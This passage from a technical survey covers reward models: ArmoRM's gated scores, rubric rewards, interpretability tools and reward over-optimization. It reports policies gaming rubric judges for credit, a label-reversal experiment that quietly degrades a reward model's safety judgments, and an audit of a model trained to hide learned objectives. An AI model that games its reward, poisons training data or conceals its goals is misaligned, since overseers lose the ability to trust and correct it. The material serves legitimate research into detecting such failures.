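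A second, smaller network, the gating network, sets the weights. It takes only the prompt as input and returns 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. It can therefore give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when the prompt is a mathematics problem. The team trained it on ten datasets of comparisons, applying the Bradley–Terry loss to ArmoRM's total score.

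Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any mixture of them would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues corrected each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

rᵢ′(a) = rᵢ(a) − λᵢ r_verbosity(a).

They chose λᵢ so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The total is then

R(a) = Σᵢ gᵢ rᵢ′(a),

where gᵢ is the weight that the gating network gives to quality i for this prompt.

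This design limits ArmoRM in two ways. It can't distinguish responses that have the same embedding in the original model. Its gating network also learns its weights from pooled comparisons, so the weights reflect how the annotators as a group traded one quality against another, and nobody decided how much safety should count on a given kind of prompt.

### Weighted sums and cycles

ArmoRM's weights are the same for every response to a prompt, so its total is an ordinary scalar score. Huang and colleagues point out that adding up several scores this way keeps preferences transitive, whatever the weights.

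The separate scores can nevertheless explain a cycle. Suppose someone compares two responses by asking which is better on most of three qualities.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A beats B on helpfulness and correctness, B beats C on helpfulness and safety, and C beats A on correctness and safety. This is the three-annotator cycle with qualities in place of annotators. Summing the scores with equal weights gives a three-way tie, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the order A, B, C. Neither sum reproduces the cycle, but an overseer who has the nine scores can reconstruct it and see which qualities decide each comparison.

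### Accuracy in 2024 and since

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its embeddings. Its largest improvements were on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). Some of the gain may come from additional ratings and comparisons rather than separate scores. A reward model with 340 billion parameters scored only slightly higher, at 89.3.

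According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it was released. By September 2025, it ranked 24th in the list Christian and colleagues used to choose models. When Liu and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, ArmoRM averaged 67.4 across seven benchmarks, while the best single-score model of similar size averaged 88.6.

Most of that gap is probably due to data. An older Skywork model, which also returns a single score but learned from only 80,000 pairs, averaged 69.1 on the same benchmarks, close to ArmoRM. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists accuracies on the hardest pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark, where the better answer has the plainer style: 55.8% for ArmoRM, 49.3% for the older Skywork model, and 93.5% for the newest one. ArmoRM's correction for verbosity may have helped it against models of its own generation, but better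 data helped far more.

### Written rubrics

ArmoRM scores every response on the same 19 qualities. Newer systems often use a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift from fixed rubrics to ones that a model generates for each prompt.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. It labelled each criterion, and the team converted the labels to weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A judge model then marks each criterion j as met (cⱼ = 1) or not met (cⱼ = 0), and the reward is

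r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, one important criterion and one pitfall. A response that satisfies all but the important criterion scores 1.9/2.6 = 0.73, and the log records which criterion it missed.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall. In a test on 1,000 health conversations, a policy trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one whose judge had no rubric. The criteria helped, but the overseer again sees only one number, which can't be broken down into scores for each criterion. The team considers an explicit sum of those scores easier to interpret but harder to tune.

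When the task is to pick the better response, rubric-based models trail the best single-score ones. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, which trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn. It scored 63.2 on a benchmark of writing preferences, ahead of an earlier rubric-based model at 60.3. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports 60.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The benchmark's own paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), lists a Skywork single-score model of the same size at 84.1. (The first average covers five categories and the second six, so the comparison is rough.)

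A rubric can make a judge worse. In *Beyond Rubrics*, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to use rubrics scored 51.3 on RewardBench 2 with rubrics it had written itself and 56.5 without rubrics.

Multi-objective reward models give an overseer more information than a scalar model does. Whether that information is reliable depends on what the scores measure, whether they are independent, which objectives the model omits, and how the weights affect the final reward.

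### Scores and their names

A reward model can score a quality only as well as its raters did. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how well annotators agreed on each quality in its dataset. After extensive filtering, Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more, was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. A model trained on the coherence ratings therefore has a much less definite target than the label "coherence" suggests.

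Two scores with the same name can also measure different things. ArmoRM has one helpfulness score based on human ratings and another based on GPT-4's. Its developers kept them apart because the raters had followed different instructions.

Scores can become less reliable when they are used to train a policy, because the policy can learn to satisfy the judge instead of the criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by comparing the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

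| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the late gains on named criteria were therefore false by the panel's standard. Its most common error was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the response met only one part. It also gave credit for claims that the response only implied, and for claims that were on the right topic but did not make the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many. The panel can be wrong too, though its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

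An overseer can check this premise more easily than most claims about a reward model. A person can read a response and see whether a sentence such as "the response recommends seeing a doctor within 24 hours" is true of it. With a coherence score of 0.7, the person has much less to check.

### One impression, several names

Separate scores add little if raters or models form a general impression of a response and repeat it under every heading. Correlations alone can't show whether this happens. In HelpSteer2, ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so either one accounts for about 89% of the variance in the other. Annotators may have repeated a general impression, but the two ratings would also correlate because wrong answers are usually unhelpful. Helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.06, so the annotators did not give every quality the same rating.

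In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) designed a better test and applied it to language models that rate texts. To test ratings of relevance, for example, they grouped texts that people had rated equally relevant, then split each group in half by how close each text's other ratings were to its relevance rating. A model that considers only relevance should be about equally accurate on both halves, while one that follows a general impression should be less accurate on the half where the ratings are further apart.

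They tested ten language models on summaries, conversations and stories, with up to three ways of prompting each model. Every combination of model and prompting method was significantly less accurate at judging at least one quality where the qualities diverged, and none was significantly more accurate on any quality. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps in accuracy, and telling a judge to ignore the other qualities did not consistently help. Deleting irrelevant remarks from the judge's written reasoning before it gave a score reduced the average gap, which had been between 16 and 18 points, by about two points (on a scale where a perfect correlation is 100).

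The exception was a method that splits a summary into individual facts and checks each one against the source document. Its gap was 5 to 6 points, which was not statistically significant. General-purpose judges rating the same quality had gaps of 12 to 22 points. The general impression seems to affect scores less when the questions are narrow and have checkable answers.

This matters for the example at the start of the section, where response 1 is very helpful but unsafe, so the two qualities diverge. A judge with a favourable general impression of that response may give it a safety score of 0.5 instead of 0.2. With helpfulness and safety each weighted 0.5, response 1 would then win by 0.70 to 0.65.

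ArmoRM computes its scores by regression, so these results don't apply to it directly. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found that ArmoRM's internal directions for four qualities all pointed partly the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95 (1 means identical directions). In a single-score Skywork model, the range was 0.53 to 0.92. This suggests that ArmoRM separates some qualities better, but not cleanly. A more direct test would change one quality of a response, for example by inserting a factual error, and check whether only the relevant scores change. Li and Chaturvedi note that such edits are hard to make for some qualities, including relevance.

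### What the list leaves out

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy using one generic list of criteria, such as "response is concise", for every prompt. This policy did worse than policies trained with criteria written for each question, because the generic list missed what particular questions required and the usual ways answers to them fail. ArmoRM also uses a fixed list, so it may have the same weakness.

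Rubrics written for each prompt can also be incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues took a policy trained with the stronger judge and had capable models compare its answers with those of the original policy. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained policy had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that a response meets by including something, but its factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had declined.

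All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so a policy could raise its score by adding material. The trained policy's answers were longer and contained more claims, which gave it more chances to be wrong. These changes occurred together with the decline, but the study does not show that the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion caused it. An overseer who watched only the scores on the named criteria would have seen steady improvement. Better judges marking the same criteria would also have missed the decline, which was revealed by a judgment that did not depend on those criteria.

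### Weights on paper and in practice

The weights are the easiest part to log, but a criterion's influence also depends on how its scores vary. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as

Δₖ = (average score when responses meet criterion k) − (average score when they don't).

A criterion's effective weight is wₖΔₖ, its logged weight multiplied by its gain. Suppose two criteria each have a logged weight of 0.5, but the judge is less confident about the second, so their gains are 30 and 10. Their effective weights are then 15 and 5, and the first criterion counts three times as much. These gains are realistic. For one judge that scored criteria by the log odds of answering "yes", gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

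Equalizing the gains made the rankings worse, even when Fan and colleagues used the true labels to do it. The share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. The team instead limited how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two responses, which improved the rankings.

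An overseer learns more from each quality's contribution to a comparison, wᵢ(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)), because it combines the weight with the actual gap in scores. The 0.24 and −0.10 at the start of the section are examples.

ArmoRM's correction for verbosity gives the verbosity score a weight in the total that the gating network's output doesn't show. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and a λ of 0.5, and safety has a weight of 0.2 and a λ of 0.3, the verbosity score has a weight of −(0.40 + 0.06) = −0.46. The weights also mean little for qualities that nearly coincide. If the model's helpfulness and correctness scores correlate as strongly as the human ratings do, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the ranking, so either could have the larger weight. Anyone with the model can read the weights for a prompt, but explaining them requires interpreting a network with three hidden layers.

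### Ratings, and people to choose the qualities

A multi-objective model needs a separate rating for each quality. These ratings are expensive, and anonymous comparisons don't contain them. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators rated some 21,000 responses on five qualities, with an average of 3.4 annotators per response. The team discarded about half of the annotations. For each response, it kept the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most, and it dropped pairs with helpfulness ratings that still differed by more than two points. This filtering makes the scores more consistent, but it also removes some of the lasting disagreement that an overseer might want to see as a spread within each score.

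Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attribute the weak performance of many multi-objective models to a shortage of good ratings. When they averaged such a model's scores with those of a separately trained scalar model and used the result to pick the best of many responses, the combination did worse than the scalar model alone. They instead train both kinds of score on a shared embedding, so that plentiful comparisons improve the scores for individual objectives and scarce ratings improve the overall score. On unfamiliar prompts, policies trained with the joint model were less prone to reward hacking.

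The overall score worked about as well alone as it did averaged with the named scores. A developer might therefore train the policy on the overall score and show the named ones to overseers. But the named scores would then not be part of the reward, so they might not explain why a particular response won.

Someone also has to choose which qualities to score. Existing datasets largely determined ArmoRM's list, which has five scores for computer code and one for safety. In the student-aid example, a single helpfulness rating averaged over all users would have to reflect how much the grant information matters to a fifth of them. Ratings of "usefulness to low-income applicants" would measure this directly, if the raters knew enough to judge. But a developer would first have to realize that these applicants need different information, and nothing in the anonymous comparisons identifies them.

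## Inspecting what a feedback model has learned

A multi-objective reward model scores only the qualities its developers chose. To find problems nobody anticipated, an overseer can test a model on many responses, trace its calculations, or read the judgments it learned from. A single score per response makes testing and tracing much easier, because the overseer can sort any number of responses by score, read the highest and lowest, and follow one number back through the network.

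### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were in the top twenty on RewardBench at the time.

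The table gives examples from two models by the same developer.

| Base model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" | Violent crimes, slurs, "Hitler", "blacks", "pathologist" |
| Llama 3.2 3B | "freedom", "life", "connection", "imagination" | Fragments of computer code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups scored badly because they appear mostly in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. This is supported by the fact that many words scored badly both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing. If the scores reflected an opinion about greatness, words that scored badly on the first question should have scored well on the second. When the team searched for short strings with extreme scores from the Gemma 2 2B model, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring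 answers to both questions, so the model seems to penalize the word itself regardless of the question.

The team then had all ten models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two items they rank higher. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers, so two models agreed on about 78% of pairs, and a model and the volunteers on about 65%. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

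The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so a difference from their ranking doesn't prove a model wrong. The differences between models are more informative, because all ten were built to predict human preferences and did well on the same benchmark. An overseer who had inspected one would still have known little about what another ranked first.

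One-word answers are also unlike the text a policy normally writes, and a word that scores low on its own may not lower the score of a paragraph that contains it. The scan is most useful for deciding what to test next. An overseer who finds a group's name among the lowest scores can write pairs of full responses that differ only in which group they mention, and compare their scores.

Christian and colleagues consider it a drawback of DPO that it leaves no reward model to inspect. When they looked at the most probable answers of fine-tuned language models, they mostly found common words such as "The" and "A". An overseer who also has the starting model could instead scan implicit rewards by running each model once, but would have to discount very unlikely tokens.

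### The cost of scanning pairs

At a thousand calculations per second, a scalar reward model would score all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary in less than two minutes. A pairwise model that reads both responses together would have to compare about 5 billion pairs, which would take 58 days, or 116 if the overseer also checked both orders of presentation.

Sorting the tokens would take fewer than 2 million comparisons. But sorting assumes that preferences are transitive, so if they contain cycles, the result depends on which pairs the procedure compared. The overseer could instead compare every token with the same 50 opponents, which takes 5 million comparisons, or about 83 minutes. The ranking would then depend on the choice of opponents, as it does in IPO.

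The General Preference Model avoids most of this cost because it reads each response once and returns an embedding. In two dimensions, let m be the average embedding of all the tokens. The average log odds of token a against the whole vocabulary are then

a₁m₂ − a₂m₁,

so 100,000 readings are enough to rank every token by its transitive component. The overseer can then calculate the cyclic component for any pair of interest. A scan of a scalar model is just as cheap but has no cyclic component to find.

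### Tracing a score through the network

A scan shows which responses score highly but not how the model arrived at the scores. Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, released in April 2026, traces a score to parts of the network. A scalar reward model calculates its score from the response's embedding, h, as

r = w · h + b,

where the weights w, called the reward direction, are the same for every response. Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, and h is the total after the last layer. The score therefore splits into one contribution from each component. The two models that Nadaf tested, a Skywork model with a single score and ArmoRM, each have 32 layers with two components, an attention block and a feed-forward block.

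Applying w to the running total after each layer shows where in the network the preferred response gains its lead in score. In the Skywork model, the lead reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whichever quality the test pairs were about. In ArmoRM, it reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, with much more variation from pair to pair.

Nadaf then tested whether the components with the largest contributions also change the score most when their output is exchanged between the preferred and the rejected response. For each model, Nadaf ran the test on one pair for each of three qualities and compared the rankings of the 64 components by contribution and by change in score. The average correlation was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block had the largest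 contribution, 5.6 points, but exchanging its output left the score almost unchanged. Exchanging the output of the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30 points.

Nadaf's explanation is that everything later in the network depends on the early layers, whereas other components can make up for a change in a late one. This doesn't explain the last block well, since no later component can compensate for it. Part of the mismatch may come from how the library measures the two quantities, and six tests are too few to settle the matter. For now, an overseer should use the contributions to decide where to look and then confirm any finding with an exchange. Calculating the contributions takes about 10 seconds per pair, while exchanging every component takes about 30 minutes.

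The library can also add a concept's direction to the network's internal state and measure the effect on the score. In the Skywork model, adding the direction for "agreement" raised the score by about 1 point per unit, "confidence" raised it by 0.77, and "hedging", nearly the opposite of confidence, raised it by 0.71. The directions probably share something more general, such as overall quality, so an overseer shouldn't assume that each one represents only the concept it is named after. The "agreement" result could be a sign that the model rewards flattery, but it could also come from what the directions share.

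### Features and altered labels

A network component usually does many things at once, so knowing that it matters explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations (the numbers the layer passes on) as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognizable thing.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time, on reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The reward models had learned from about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. To find the features related to safety, they gave each one the score

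s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activity in the chosen and rejected responses. C is the average total across features, which keeps rarely active ones from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read text that activated the features furthest from zero and rated how relevant each was to safety. The team kept the 32 with the highest rating.

GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature's score was +0.59, which means it was more active in the responses people chose. It may respond to answers that recognize such material rather than promote it, but an overseer who read only the description could conclude that the reward model favours harmful content.

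For the main test, which doesn't rely on the descriptions, the team used the 32 features to find the comparisons that contributed most to safety training. They reversed the labels of some of these and trained new reward models. They also tried removing the comparisons that contributed least. The table shows RewardBench scores for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
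|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Reverse 5% of labels at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Reverse the 5% with the widest score gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Reverse the 5% that most teach safety, by the features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Remove 4% of pairs at random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Remove the 4% that least teach safety, by the features | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Reversing the labels picked out by the features lowered safety by 20 points and left chat intact, so the features identify comparisons that teach safety in particular. This is better evidence than a plausible description of the features, because it predicts what happens when someone changes the data. It doesn't establish what each of the 32 features does, and the gain from removing pairs was only about a point more than from random removal. Someone who reversed about 5,000 well-chosen labels could also badly damage a reward model's ability to judge safety,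 and an overseer who tested only general chat would see no change.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such features into the reward model, so the score depends directly on them. GPT-4o again writes the feature descriptions, so they need the same kind of check.

### Other kinds of output

Sparse autoencoders take activations from the middle of a network as input, so they work in much the same way whatever the model outputs. Tracing, however, requires a reward direction, and only a scalar reward model has exactly one.

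ArmoRM has 19, and reward-lens uses their plain average by default. But ArmoRM's actual total weights the qualities differently for each prompt and corrects them for verbosity, so the average direction traces a score that the model never returns. In the notation of the previous section, the direction that matches the total for a given prompt is

w = Σᵢ gᵢ(vᵢ − λᵢ v_verbosity),

which anyone with the model can calculate. The library can also trace each of the 19 scores separately.

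In principle, a mean-and-variance model needs only two traces, one for the mean and one for the number from which the spread is calculated. The second could show which parts of the network make the model predict disagreement about a response. Nadaf didn't test such a model. Christian and colleagues included two distributional models in their scan but ranked tokens by a single score. Ranking them by spread would show which tokens the model predicts people will disagree about most.

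In the General Preference Model, the direction that determines a response's log odds of winning depends on the opponent. Suppose the model calculates response a's two coordinates as v₁ · h and v₂ · h. Ignoring the step that scales every embedding to length 1, a's log odds against a fixed opponent b then follow the direction b₂v₁ − b₁v₂. An overseer who has traced why a beat b therefore needs a new trace to find out why a lost to c. A model that reads both responses together has a single direction for the log odds, but a component's contribution may draw on both texts, so an overseer can't always attribute it to one of them.

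### Where reward models depart from their labels

None of these tools can show an overseer whether the model's scores match the preferences of the people it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) checked this by scoring the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with two versions of a small open reward model. The second version had trained on HH-RLHF in addition to the first version's data. In 26% of pairs, the second version still gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. Both versions did so in 18% of pairs, and in the other 8% only the second did, even though it had trained on those labels.

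Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark which responses were helpful and which were harmless. It found no difference between the two responses in 73% of pairs. On the rest, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model did, but only 34% of the time when neither did. The researchers conclude that noisy labels partly explain why reward models disagree with human labels, since the models often disagreed when the rejected response looked good or the chosen one looked bad.

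This is plausible, and 26% isn't surprising given how often annotators disagree. But two language models can also share a bias, as the paper acknowledges. HH-RLHF also mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, so a label that looks wrong for helpfulness may be right for harmlessness. The comparison gives an overseer about 42,000 pairs to examine, but HH-RLHF doesn't identify its annotators, so nobody can check whether a few people labeled most of those pairs.

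### Describing preferences in words

Other methods skip the reward model and summarize the dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two responses in each pair. The autoencoder learns 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a second one checks the description on new pairs. The paper then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred if length stays the same.

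| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | −31 points |
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 points |
| Complies with violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14 points |
| Uses slang or informal language | Reddit | +7 points |
| Emphasizes sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 points |

Developers often combine such datasets. A reward model trained on both LMArena and HH-RLHF would receive conflicting labels about refusals, and its input would not show which dataset each label came from. An overseer can see this conflict in the table before any training. Movva and colleagues also relabelled the LMArena examples in which voters had preferred a harmful response to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 37% higher on safety in RewardBench 2, with no loss in overall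 performance.

The first two steps describe how the responses in a dataset differ, without using the labels. Annotators can only express preferences about these differences. In PRISM, which has responses from 21 language models, pairs often differ in whether the model engages with a controversial topic. In Community Alignment, where the responses come from one model asked for diverse answers, pairs differ more in content and values. A developer could therefore find out, for example, that all the candidate answers are secular before paying anyone to compare them.

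The features are incomplete. When used to predict labels, they achieve on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The team left out questions with objectively correct answers because the method is unlikely to detect correctness. They also compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. That is good for a method that never saw the explanations, but the features still miss many of the annotators' stated reasons.

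*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for written principles instead. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices in a dataset, and the algorithm groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. It then tests the remaining principles on the data and discards those that explain it poorly. The measure of success is agreement, the percentage of the original labels that a language model reproduces when it follows the principles. The evaluation used artificial data with known principles and real data, including PRISM. High agreement shows that the principles are sufficient to predict people's choices, but different principles could predict them equally well. If the more detailed answers are also the more accurate ones, "prefer detail" and "prefer accuracy" would both reproduce the labels.

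### What better records recover

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, show how much records about annotators and responses can reveal. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, then did the same with Community Alignment. For each pair of responses, they compared the average probability the model gave the human's choice when trained with the pair and when trained without it. A large difference means the model had to memorize the pair because it couldn't predict the choice from other pairs.

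PRISM records which language model wrote each response, and that model's identity was the strongest predictor of what the reward model memorized. The reward model had learned to recognize the style of language models that people usually like, and it did much worse on new pairs where an unpopular model had written the better answer. Without those records, an overseer might have seen only that the reward model gave higher scores to a certain style.

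In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on new judgments from people with no education beyond secondary school. Their English was no weaker than other annotators', and they discussed similar topics. But nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at including more people with less education. Average accuracy would have hidden the problem, and without the recruitment records, overseers could easily have attributed it to education alone.

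Records like these weaken the third premise of the case against the single score, that overseers can't easily get the missing structure elsewhere. They could reveal the minority in the student-aid example and the opposed rankings behind the three-annotator cycle. Movva and colleagues use the annotator codes in Community Alignment to estimate how much each person cares about particular features. These estimates improve predictions of the person's other choices, even with only a few examples per person.

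An archive of judgments still lacks answers to questions nobody asked, such as how much the grant information is worth to a student or whether an annotator would choose the same response next week. It also covers only the responses that people compared, while the policy keeps generating new ones. To predict who would object to a new response, the overseer needs a model trained on the separate judgments rather than a scalar model trained on the pooled labels.

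### Inferring objectives from behaviour

Outsiders often have neither the judgments nor the reward model. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to infer the reward from what a trained policy writes. They pair each of its answers with the original model's answer to the same prompt and treat the trained policy's answer as preferred. Many reward functions could fit the same preferences, so the method estimates a probability distribution over them instead of choosing one. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

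The method works through the data in five rounds, narrowing the range of plausible weights each time. The researchers tested it mainly on policies trained to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. When they trained a new policy on the reward inferred after the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. On a separate test of helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the preferred answer about 73% of the time.

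These policies were trained on a single score, so the method had one to recover. In other cases, a narrowing range doesn't show that a single score exists, because more comparisons narrow the range even when no score fits them. Given enough judgments from the three-annotator cycle, the method would estimate with high confidence that all three responses deserve the same reward. Its uncertainty estimates are more useful for flagging unfamiliar text. They rose almost in step with a response's distance from the training data, although much of this follows from the formula, which makes uncertainty grow as features move away from their average.

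A policy may also have learned to conceal its objective. In 2025, Anthropic held a blind auditing exercise in which researchers tried to discover what a model had secretly learned. *Diff Mining* (2026) says that training had given the model 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, for example that they score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs.

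*Diff Mining* recovers several of these beliefs by looking for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The tokens it finds include "chocolate", "Kotlin" (one belief is that reward models penalize a feature of that programming language) and "AI", which points to the theme that all 52 beliefs share. The method requires token probabilities from the model before and after fine-tuning, and an outside auditor may have only the finished model. The tokens also indicate topics rather than behaviour, so an auditor who finds "chocolate" still has to ask the model for recipes to see how it behaves.

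## Detecting errors and reward hacking

Most tools for inspecting a feedback model work on a finished model. An overseer would rather notice problems during training, but a policy's scores rise whether it is improving or hacking the reward.

### Why a rising score is weak evidence

During training, developers usually track the average reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) calls these the standard training dashboard and points out that neither reveals reward hacking. The reward goes up because training pushes it up, and the KL divergence stays within the limit the developers set.

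A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how this happens. The starting model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49%, and a bad one 2%. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64 because it overrates a feature of the bad answer. The table shows the best policy under RLHF as β, the weight of the drift penalty, decreases.

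| β | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 3.51 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 94% |

True quality improves at first and then falls below its starting value, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Testing the reward model on the starting model's answers would have done little to reveal this, because the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly and the bad answer is rare.

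Researchers call this pattern over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people. The gold model labelled comparisons, the team trained other reward models on those labels, and the gold model then scored the policies that resulted. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

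R = d(α − γ log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and γ are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. With α = 1 and γ = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back to zero at about 148. An overseer can't read the peak off the training log, because fitting the two constants takes measurements of true quality.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments of the policy's answers replace the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before DPO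 finishes its first pass through the data, and that the pattern is similar across training methods and model sizes.

### How far the data can take a policy

More preference data should delay the decline, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate by how much. They treat the true quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move up to a KL divergence of B from its starting model, and developers have M comparisons, the average gain in true quality is at most

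σ √(2 × min{B, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the policy, since moving by B is roughly as good as picking the best of e^B random responses. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others.

Once B exceeds the logarithm, further movement can't raise the ceiling, and more data raises it only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the second limit by 37%.

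The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on its labels. The highest true quality each smaller model could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest model, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain there, but M and its square root fitted much worse.

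A developer could use this result to set a limit on movement before training starts. However, nobody knows p for real prompts, so the formula doesn't supply a number. It also gives only a ceiling on the gain, not the point where quality starts to fall.

### Warnings from outside the reward

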